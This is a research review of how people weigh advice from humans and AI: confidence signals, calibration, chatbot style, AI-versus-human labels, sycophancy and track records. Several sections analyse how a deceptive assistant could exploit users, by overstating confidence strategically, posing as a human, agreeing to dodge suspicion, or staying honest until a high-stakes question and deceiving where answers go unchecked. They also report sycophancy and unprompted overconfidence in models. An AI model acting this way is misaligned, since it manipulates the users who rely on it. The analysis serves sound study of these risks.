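*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) tracked how advisors adjust their confidence from moment to moment. At the start of each round, a client chose which of two advisors to follow in looking for a reward hidden in a black or a white urn. The advisors then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The mix of colours gave the probability that the reward was in the black urn, so the researchers could compare each advisor's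 stated confidence with the evidence.

Participants playing the advisor overstated their confidence on average, and did so more when the client had chosen the rival. They exaggerated most when they had been doing better than the rival and the client ignored them anyway. The client and the rival were computer programs in most of these experiments, but the pattern also appeared when people played all three parts. About a third of participants instead tended to be more confident when the client had chosen them. Money can't fully explain the exaggeration, since some groups received a fixed payment however often the client picked them.

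The findings partly match an earlier theory by Bayarri and DeGroot, in which an advisor with no influence should make bold claims to gain it, and one with influence should hedge to keep it. An AI assistant that followed this strategy would be most overconfident with sceptical users, and its cautious answers to users who already trusted it would not prove that it was honest.

Checking answers afterwards may not stop experts from guessing. In a theoretical model by Backus and Little (2018), weak experts are more likely not to know an answer, so admitting ignorance makes an expert look weak. Experts who don't know the answer do better to guess, because the guess may turn out to be right. Fact-checking alone never makes these experts say "I don't know", but they may say it when the decision-maker can also find out whether the question had a knowable answer.

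### What models know and what users think they know

Researchers can compare how confident a language model seems to users with a measure of the model's own confidence. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, including, for a multiple-choice question, each of the answers A to D. Users don't normally see these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each participant judged 40 questions, either from academic and professional subjects or from trivia.

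The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than users' ratings did. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model had given the right answer a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Users had rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

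Users also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This finding calls for some caution, because the researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People accustomed to better performance would expect more, but that doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old, and the size of the gap may have changed.

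In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal probability, and varied the length of the explanation. Users' confidence closely followed the wording. Users were also more confident after long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than after short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident when the answer came with only a statement of certainty. Longer explanations did not make users better at spotting errors.

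Length may once have been a fair sign of a person's knowledge, since it takes some effort to write a plausible page about a subject one doesn't understand, but a language model can produce that page in seconds. The experiment also shows that an assistant could be misused with little effort, since a brief instruction to say that it was sure was enough to make users more confident.

Honest wording helps up to a point. Among the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, users judged the answers' accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A warning that an answer may be wrong is of little use to someone with no other source to turn to. Few participants knew the subjects, and across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer,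 they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

The way an AI phrases its doubt also affects how much people rely on its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. An assistant could therefore disclose its doubt but phrase it so that few users act on it.

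### Miscalibration that helps the user

An AI that overstates its confidence can also make people more accurate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to train a model that predicted how people respond to an AI's advice and stated confidence. They then used this model to distort the AI's stated confidence in ways meant to improve people's final answers. Hundreds of participants were tested across four tasks, and people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was, even if its original confidence had been well calibrated.

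Exaggerated confidence can improve people's judgments if they discount advice too heavily. A person who should give advice a weight of 0.80 but gives it 0.40 will do better if the exaggeration raises that weight. A developer could therefore introduce exaggerated confidence with good intentions and have accuracy figures to justify it.

The same method can also serve a harmful aim. Someone with a record of how users respond to different levels of stated confidence could use it to find the level that sells the most insurance. Even when the aim is good, the method gives users a false idea of how reliable the AI is, and they can't tell whether the aim is good or harmful.

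### Conversational style and false health claims

An assistant can also gain credibility by being pleasant to talk to. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer from either a more or a less conversational version of the chatbot. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

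The researchers attribute this to a common belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, which normally makes people wary of them. A conversational manner weakened that belief. It also makes an answer feel tailored to the person asking, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways for users to check the answers. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. One of them had to click it before continuing, and the other could ignore it. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

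People who click an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with, but this can't explain the effect of a button that everyone has to click. A more serious limit is that the researchers ran the checking tool honestly, whereas a company behind a misleading assistant could supply a misleading check too. The participants had also picked their question from a list for a product test. A frightened patient might check more carefully, or be more eager to believe the claim about ginger.

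### Titles, credentials and claimed expertise

Confidence usually applies to a particular answer, but a claim of expertise applies to the advisor, so it can lead people to give more weight to everything the advisor says, including answers outside the claimed field. Bailey and colleagues found that people move further towards advice when its description suggests high quality.

A claim to have better information may work the same way. Sah and colleagues told judges that the advisors had seen full-body photographs. In the first study, the average weight of advice was 0.71, far above the usual 0.39 across experiments, though other differences between the experiments could explain part of that gap. An assistant can make a similar claim by saying it has reviewed the latest clinical guidelines.

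A doctor's title normally rests on a credential that takes years to earn, that patients can look up and that a regulator can revoke. Someone setting up a chatbot can make it present itself as an experienced pharmacist with one line of instructions. The chatbot may be able to answer many questions about medicines correctly, which makes the label more persuasive, but no regulator has examined it and it has no licence that could be revoked.

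Even a genuine expert may be biased, because expertise reduces an advisor's errors without reducing any bias. In the earlier example of an advisor with a bias of 20, halving the advisor's typical error from 10 to 5 raises the best weight only from 0.44 to 0.48. If a judge trusts the expert label and gives the advice a weight of 0.94, which would be right for an equally expert but unbiased advisor, the judge's estimate shifts by about 19 on average in the direction the biased expert wants.

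### Do models inflate these signals without instructions?

An assistant can adopt a firm tone, add digits to a number, write a long explanation or claim expertise with almost no effort. A record of correct answers that the user can check is harder to fake, although an advisor could build one to exploit it later. Support from an outside source is also harder to fake, provided the user opens the source and reads it.

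There is evidence that models have overstated their confidence without being told to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the answers the models called certain were wrong. Training probably contributes to this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's internal probabilities were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues also examined the human ratings used in this kind of training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

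These findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, and they suggest that sounding confident was a habit rather than a strategy. A strategic assistant would sound surest where it had most to gain, for example when recommending its owner's products. But even the habit would help a misaligned assistant, because if it sounds equally sure of everything, users can't tell its slanted answers from its reliable ones by tone.

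## Whether people weigh advice differently when it comes from a machine

Users of an AI assistant usually know that it is a machine, and this may affect how much weight they give its advice. The results of two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict. In one, people avoided an algorithm (a procedure for calculating an answer) even when it forecast better than a person. In the other, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Anyone who wants to steer users through an assistant can often choose whether to present its advice as a machine's or a person's, so they have an interest in knowing which gets more weight.

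### Turning away from an algorithm that errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, who was either the participant or someone else. In one task, the forecaster ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as the number of major airports. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model, the human or both had performed, while others saw no results.

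Participants who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Choosing it less often lowered their accuracy, since the model was better on average than a single participant. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. One explanation is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so its errors stand out.

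Algorithm aversion has come to mean preferring human judgement even where an algorithm is at least as accurate. Researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that that study's participants chose the model more often than the human when they had seen no forecasts.

### The same advice under two labels

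Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the estimate was the average from an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from that study's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. Other participants forecast the chart positions of songs or predicted how attractive and funny a fictional person would find a potential date. The table gives the average weight of advice under each label.

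| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a person's weight, repeated | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. The attraction experiment found this tendency, but the 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome expected, on average, that participants would give more weight to advice labeled as coming from a person.

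The algorithm label also made people more confident in their estimates. Before and after getting the advice, participants in the first experiment rated the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth. The rating rose by about 9 percentage points with the algorithm label and 4 with the human one.

The man weighed 164 pounds, so participants would have done best to adopt the advice almost completely. The algorithm label only reduced their egocentric discounting, so none of this amounts to overreliance. The repeated experiment is also a less fair comparison than the others, because the human advisor was described as a single other participant, and someone might sensibly expect a calculation to be more accurate than a stranger's guess.

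### What reconciles the findings

Whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the disagreement, since participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had no record of its errors. But people who see an error don't always give up on the algorithm for good. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), people played a forecasting game in which they decided how high to stack sandbags against a flood. They received identical forecasts, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first forecast was bad enough to cost them 30% of their starting money, and the other nine were good.

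The bad forecast did not reduce people's use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's, and they used the algorithm's advice more in later rounds. Over the whole game, they gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40, against 0.31 for the expert's. With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference just after the error. Participants also kept receiving good forecasts and could see the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they had reason to treat the bad forecast as an exception. In the 2015 experiments, people had to commit their pay to one forecaster and could not change their minds in this way.

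People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is another person's judgment or their own. Logg and colleagues gave the airline task to 403 people without showing them any past performance. Some chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and others chose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be ordinary egocentric discounting.

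People seem more willing to take a machine's advice on some tasks than on others. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and one in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. With logic problems, however, people agreed more with the same argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. The result on romantic attraction doesn't fit a simple division in which people want machines for facts and humans for matters of taste. But predicting what a stranger will like is a forecast, unlike choosing a film for oneself.

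Leffrang and colleagues cite another possible reason, which is that patients fear an AI will overlook what is unique about them. This fear may apply less to a chatbot, since users can describe their circumstances at length and get an answer that refers to those circumstances.

A doctor is also an expert, while the human advisors in Logg and colleagues' experiments were ordinary participants. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research that compared AI with human experts on medical and financial decisions. People gave the experts' recommendations more weight, though how much more depended on the context. So people may give an algorithm's advice more weight than an unknown layperson's, but not more than a specialist's.

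People with relevant expertise also give less weight to advice from algorithms. In a final experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. The same caution would have helped them if the advice had been slanted, but the result doesn't suggest that they could tell good advice from bad.

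These findings may not apply to chatbots. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. Few people would describe talking to a chatbot about their marriage in those terms.

### What investors say they want and what they follow

Newer experiments on financial advice use AI systems closer to today's assistants. They study people's choice of which advisor to consult separately from their choice of whether to follow the advice.

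In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025), 1,176 people across three experiments received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most picked the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. The recommendations may also have differed in quality or style, so the AI label may not fully explain why people followed ChatGPT more often.

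Participants who saw how their investments were doing along the way favoured AI less. This resembles the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but a loss doesn't necessarily mean the advice was wrong, because a sound investment can lose money by chance. Merkle suggests that the results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, conducted with Andreas Kappes, that measured preference and advice-taking in the same people. Participants first said which kind of advisor they preferred, then played an investment game. In each round, they chose an amount, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

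In the first experiment, participants' average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), which slightly favours a human. They gave advice an average weight of 0.43, with no detectable difference between advice from an AI and advice from a human. The larger experiment replicated these results. However, people with a strong preference gave more weight to advice from the kind of advisor they favoured, so Musso (2024) goes too far in a conference abstract of the same title by calling preference and the use of advice independent of each other.

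Preference and use can differ because they involve different comparisons. People choosing an advisor compare a human with an AI, but once they have a recommendation from one of them, they compare it with their own opinion. In the second experiment, people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did.

Not every experiment has found the same result. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts varied the label on investment advice given to 384 people. They gave more weight to advice labelled human, but further analysis found this effect only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. If that holds, a human label would help an advisor who urges caution but do little for one trying to sell more. The pattern was unexpected and came from splitting the data, so it needs a separate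 test.

Surveys show people's preference for human advice but can easily mislead about how they behave. *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,100 American investors by the consultancy KPMG and SIFMA, a securities industry trade association whose members sell investment advice from people. It found falling trust in AI-only advice and growing demand for human guidance in every generation. In a survey of 836 British retail investors cited by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), 54% had already used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

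### Higher trust, similar donations

In the investment experiments, people who leaned towards human advisors still followed advice from AI. People can also praise an AI advisor that appears to have had little effect on what they did.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a control group had no chat. Everyone knew which kind of advisor they were supposed to have. Both advice groups stated a provisional donation before the chat.

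| | AI advisor | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Words written by the advisor | 525 | 65 |
| Advisors who affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% |
| Advisors who named an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount, where named | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

The control group gave £30.40 on average, and none of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. Participants said the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisors had, but the amounts they had planned to give before the chat still predicted their final donations very well.

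Yet this doesn't rule out AI advice changing donations. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the control group, and the evidence against an effect in that comparison was weak. Averages can also be equal when advice leads some people to give more and others to give less. More importantly, nobody had instructed the AI to raise or lower donations, and when it named an amount, the figure was much the same as a human advisor's. Two advisors who recommend similar amounts should produce similar donations even if people trust one of them more.

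The AI appears to have adapted to the people it advised. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the same model without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. A developer who tested the model only this way would have got a poor idea of the advice users received.

Maier and colleagues measured this tendency to go along with users in two ways. Participants rated how far the advice matched their initial opinion and whether the advisor had reassured them, disagreed with them or contradicted them. On this 7-point scale, the AI scored 5.68 and the human advisors 4.81. The researchers also had a language model classify the conversations, which produced the table's percentages for affirming the person's choice. The AI never challenged participants outright, and only 3% of human advisors did.

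The paper calls this sycophancy, but the term strictly means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warrant. There is no correct way to split a lottery prize, so some of the agreement may have been fair. People who found their advisor more agreeable also found it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. This should worry anyone relying on users to notice manipulation. The correlation doesn't show which impression came first, but an advisor that wanted to avoid suspicion would have good reason to agree.

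Advice that pushes in a definite direction seems to have more effect. *Corrupted by algorithms?* (Leib and colleagues, 2024), cited by Maier and colleagues, reports an experiment in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. People don't seem to need a human adviser's permission to behave badly. In a later experiment by Leib and colleagues, the source of the advice affected how responsible a selfish person seemed, but not how much others paid to punish them.

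Maier and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people playing economic games preferred human advice, and that it led them to behave more generously than AI advice did. Generosity may depend partly on what another person will think, which would give a human advisor an advantage unrelated to the quality of the advice.

### Which label would help a bad actor

The experiments by Logg and colleagues suggest how much influence an AI label might add. If the weights of 0.45 for an algorithm and 0.30 for a person held for dishonest advice, overstating a figure by 60 would raise the final estimate by 27 under the algorithm label and 18 under the human one. The extra 9 is a worthwhile gain for a dishonest advisor, but it applies to numerical questions where the human alternative isn't an expert and users haven't seen the algorithm fail.

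An AI label can also help when the subject is embarrassing. Vereckey, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research in which people generally saw human advisers as more competent, but this advantage could disappear when clients had something embarrassing to reveal. The article advises companies to present their AI as a safe, judgement-free tool. If an assistant were misused, the same presentation could lead users to reveal debts or illnesses they would hide from a person, and a seller could then exploit that information.

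A human label is better than an AI label at getting people to ask for advice. In an invented example, 1,000 investors are offered free advice, and 600 accept when they think it comes from a professional but only 400 when they think it comes from an AI. If half of those who accept follow the professional's recommendation and 60% follow the AI's, the professional steers 300 people and the AI 240. If an AI writes the advice but a professional's name appears on it, the number depends on why people follow AI recommendations more. It is 360 if the reason is how the recommendations are written, but only 300 if the reason is the AI label. Merkle's experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

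However, users may feel deceived if they find out that an AI was passed off as a person, and they may not believe the human label anyway. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, only 64% of the people chatting with a human believed they were, even though the researchers had promised everyone that there was no deception.

Presenting advice as the joint work of an AI and a human may avoid some of these problems. Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank to study how human involvement in AI advice affects customers (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, customers found the advice more persuasive when a banker acted as gatekeeper than when it came from the AI alone, because having a human present made them more comfortable with the decision. The bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse, so customers of an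 honest bank may benefit from being persuaded.

A dishonest company could keep the banker's name and photograph but stop having the banker check the advice. Customers would probably feel just as comfortable if they believed somebody had reviewed it, though the bank experiment did not test a banker who hadn't reviewed the advice. Even honest companies sometimes emphasize the human part of their service. Logg and colleagues mention the clothing service Stitch Fix, which combined algorithms with human judgement but sent a personal note from a stylist with each delivery.

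*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them. Adding simple human-like features to the AI could close the gap in trust. An assistant that gives itself a name and expresses concern for the user might gain some of that trust while still admitting it is an AI.

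The label that earns the most trust varies by user. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes an experiment in which 3,600 Americans imagined getting stock-market advice from human experts, an AI or both together. How much they trusted the advice depended on who they were and what they already knew about AI. A company with a profile of each customer could emphasise the algorithm to one person and the human team to another, without either seeing the other's version.

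### Whether disliking AI protects people

Disliking AI can protect people from being misled by it, because it keeps them from consulting it. In Britain, 42% of people deliberately limit how much they use AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). But people who avoid AI also miss its good advice, and they may still receive AI advice that is attributed to a person.

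The Pew figures on Americans under 30 suggested that worry alone may not keep people from using AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a similar pattern in Gallup's data, where people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Because this comparison is between countries, the worried people and the daily users could be different individuals.

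The investment experiments by Musso and Kappes suggest that a mild preference for humans offers little protection to people who do see the advice. They provide less evidence about people who really dislike AI, because most participants were close to indifferent, those with strong preferences did respond to the label, and a person can prefer humans without disliking AI.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on attitudes. 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or made by AI, with guidance labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The guidance was right only half the time, so the best policy was to ignore it. When the guidance was labelled as AI, participants with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Attitudes towards humans showed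 no such link with performance when the guidance was labelled as human.

Pearson and colleagues did not assign people their attitudes to AI, so enthusiasts may differ from sceptics in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a less favourable view of AI gives some protection against worthless advice. If sceptics give less weight to everything an AI tells them, they will also benefit less from good advice.

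## Track records, feedback and an advisor that is honest until it pays to deceive

People who use the same assistant every day can judge it by its record instead of a general opinion of AI. The record is most useful when they learn the correct answer after acting on the advice, which researchers call ground-truth feedback. When they never learn it, as with many questions, they tend to judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. A hostile advisor can exploit either situation. It can earn trust with good advice and then betray it when the stakes are high, or it can give bad advice only on questions that nobody will check.

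### How people learn who gives good advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had people estimate the dates of historical events using advisors who each gave a best guess and a range around it. They found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. People could learn something about an advisor's quality even without the correct answers.

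*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the clues that Yaniv and Kleinberger thought the judges might have used. An advisor who places the signing of the US constitution somewhere between 1100 and 2020 is obviously unsure, and one who says 1450 knows little American history. A guess of 1778 may be close enough to the judge's own vague memory to seem right. These clues expose ignorance better than dishonesty, because a dishonest advisor can pick a wrong date that sounds plausible.

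Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, controlled the advice more tightly. Their 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 71% of the time. Four advisors with recorded voices then gave their opinions, sounding sure half the time and unsure the other half. Two were right on 80% of questions and two on 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she sounded sure, while the other was no more likely to be right when she sounded sure than when she sounded unsure.

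Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted the accurate and the well-calibrated advisors more, and moved their answers further towards those advisors' advice. The other half heard no tone but still moved their answers further towards the better advisors' advice. They also reported trusting those advisors more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

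### Agreement as a substitute for the correct answer

The volunteers who heard no tone could have learned from how often each advisor agreed with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

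A judge who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62.6% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54.2%. A gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy therefore produces a gap of about 8 points in agreement, which is hard to notice. A judge who sees the correct answers needs about 40 questions with each advisor before the gap they observe is twice its standard error (a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance), while one who only counts agreements needs about 270. A judge who guesses will agree with every advisor half the time, so they can't learn from agreement which advisor is more accurate.

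Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people improve on simple counting by taking their own confidence into account. If an advisor contradicts something a judge is 95% sure of, the advisor is probably wrong. If the judge was only guessing, the disagreement is weak evidence about the advisor's accuracy. With this method, a judge can learn that an advisor is more accurate than they are, which simple counting cannot show.

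Both methods fail when the advisor shares the judge's mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement by controlling how often each advisor agreed with participants' correct answers and with their incorrect ones. The table shows the two most revealing of the four advisors.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Agrees when the judge is right | Agrees when the judge is wrong | Agrees overall |
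|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but often disagrees | 80% | 79% | 17% | 60% |
| Inaccurate but often agrees | 60% | 79% | 83% | 80% |

The accurate advisor is useful because she disagrees when the judge is wrong. The agreeable one agrees slightly more often when the judge is wrong than when the judge is right, so her agreement should make the judge a little less confident.

Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, not on how accurate she was. Accuracy had a borderline effect on how far they moved towards the advice, smaller than the effect of agreement. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did. But when two advisors were equally accurate, participants still put more trust in the one who agreed with them more often.

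This last result suggests that a lack of better evidence isn't the only reason people value agreement. *Psychology of advisor choice*, another chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, raises the possibility that people simply prefer agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. The thesis as a whole, *Exploring Social Metacognition* (Jaquiery, 2021), reports moderate evidence that people use agreement as a sign of quality when they have no feedback. Whichever explanation is right, an assistant that knows the user's opinion can agree with it every time, and a user without feedback may take this for a good track record.

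### When it pays to betray a good reputation

In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, each advisor behaved the same way throughout. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers advisors who can change their behaviour. A person must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain, and can learn about those motives only from what the advisor does. The advisor benefits from building a reputation by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when the advisor benefits from exploiting that reputation.

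A simple two-round case shows the reasoning. The judge thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the advisor is a friend, who always knows the answer and tells the truth, and a 0.2 probability that the advisor is hostile. A judge who follows the advice wins the stake if the advice is right and loses the stake if it is wrong, while a hostile advisor's gains and losses are the reverse. If the judge ignores the advice, both get 0. The stake is 1 in the first round and 5 in the second.

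The judge follows the advice in the first round because it has at least a 0.8 probability of being right. With feedback, a judge who discovers that the first answer was false knows the advisor is hostile and ignores the second piece of advice. Without feedback, the judge has no reason to stop following the advice. The table gives the hostile advisor's total gain.

| Hostile advisor's plan | With feedback | Without feedback |
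|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, then deceive | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Deceive both times | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

With feedback, the hostile advisor does best to tell the truth in the first round, giving up a payoff of 1, so that the judge will still take its advice when the stake is 5. Without feedback, it has no reason to give up that payoff.

A perfect record is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Both a friend and a patient enemy would tell the truth in the first round, so a judge who understands the game still puts the probability that the advisor is a friend at 0.8 afterwards. A judge who assumes that enemies always lie would raise it to 1, and so would fully trust a patient enemy just before it lied. Following the advice in the second round is still reasonable at 0.8, since the expected gain is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. Feedback raises the judge's expected total over both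 rounds only from 3.6 to 4, and all of that increase comes from the first round, where the stake is smaller.

The result depends on the second stake being larger. If it is x, a hostile advisor gains x − 1 by telling the truth first and 1 by deceiving at once, so it does better to wait only if x is more than 2. When every decision matters about equally, the advisor does better to deceive immediately, and feedback then exposes it. Feedback protects people least when a major question follows many minor ones, as when someone who has used an assistant for recipes and emails asks it where to invest an inheritance.

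The advisor in the example also gives up more by being honest than an AI assistant usually would. A company that plans to steer people's investments loses nothing when its assistant gives them a good recipe. If the advisor loses nothing by telling the truth in the first round, it does better by waiting to deceive whenever the second stake is larger than the first.

Real advisors also make honest mistakes, so a false answer doesn't prove that an advisor is hostile. If a friend were wrong one time in ten, a false first answer would lower the probability that the advisor is a friend from 0.8 to about 0.29 instead of to zero. That is still too low for the judge in this example to follow the second piece of advice.

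### Accurate where people can check

A hostile advisor can deceive people without losing its reputation if they can check only some of its answers. Suppose that every week the judge asks one question with a stake of 1 and later learns the answer, and another with a stake of 5 and never does. An advisor that tells the truth on the first question and deceives on the second gains a net 4 a week, or 40 over ten weeks, and its visible record stays perfect.

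Jones and colleagues point out that uncheckable questions are common. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons, so the applicant can't tell whether the assistant's advice was to blame. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a settled answer. Users can often see whether a spreadsheet formula works, and after many such successes they may conclude that the assistant is also reliable about pensions. Spot checks would expose this kind of advisor only if they covered the questions it predicts nobody will check.

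People seem to judge human advisers by the questions they understand. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australians videos of two actors playing financial advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice, and participants chose whose advice to follow. Pretests had shown that paying off debt and combining retirement accounts were easy topics, while fund fees and diversification were hard. Almost half of those pretested had mistaken the bad advice on fees for correct advice.

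After all four topics, participants compared the advisers, still without having learned the correct answers. Some had seen an adviser who gave good advice on the first and last topics, which were easy, and bad advice on the two hard ones in between. They rated this adviser about as trustworthy, competent and professional as other participants rated one who had been right every time. An adviser who gave bad advice on the easy topics and good advice on the hard ones was also right half the time, but got lower ratings for trustworthiness.

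It's reasonable to mark down an adviser who gets an easy question wrong, but participants hardly penalised errors on hard topics, where clients most need help. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of this research, also reports that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad.

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, offer an explanation for this. Suppose a client thinks the adviser is good with probability λ. A good adviser gives good advice with probability s, and a bad one with probability 1 − s. After advice that is clearly good, the client's new probability should be

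sλ / (sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ))

If the client starts at 0.5 and s is 0.75, one piece of clearly good advice raises the probability to 0.75. If the client can't judge the next two recommendations, the probability should stay there. But a client with confirmation bias (the tendency to read unclear evidence as support for what one already believes) counts both as good advice, even if both were wrong. This raises the probability to 0.90 and then to 0.96.

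In a new experiment with the same kind of videos, Agnew and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with this bias. The finding is about human advisers and the model simplifies how people think, but the mechanism doesn't require a human adviser. An AI assistant could start with a question the user already knows the answer to, then move on to one the user doesn't.

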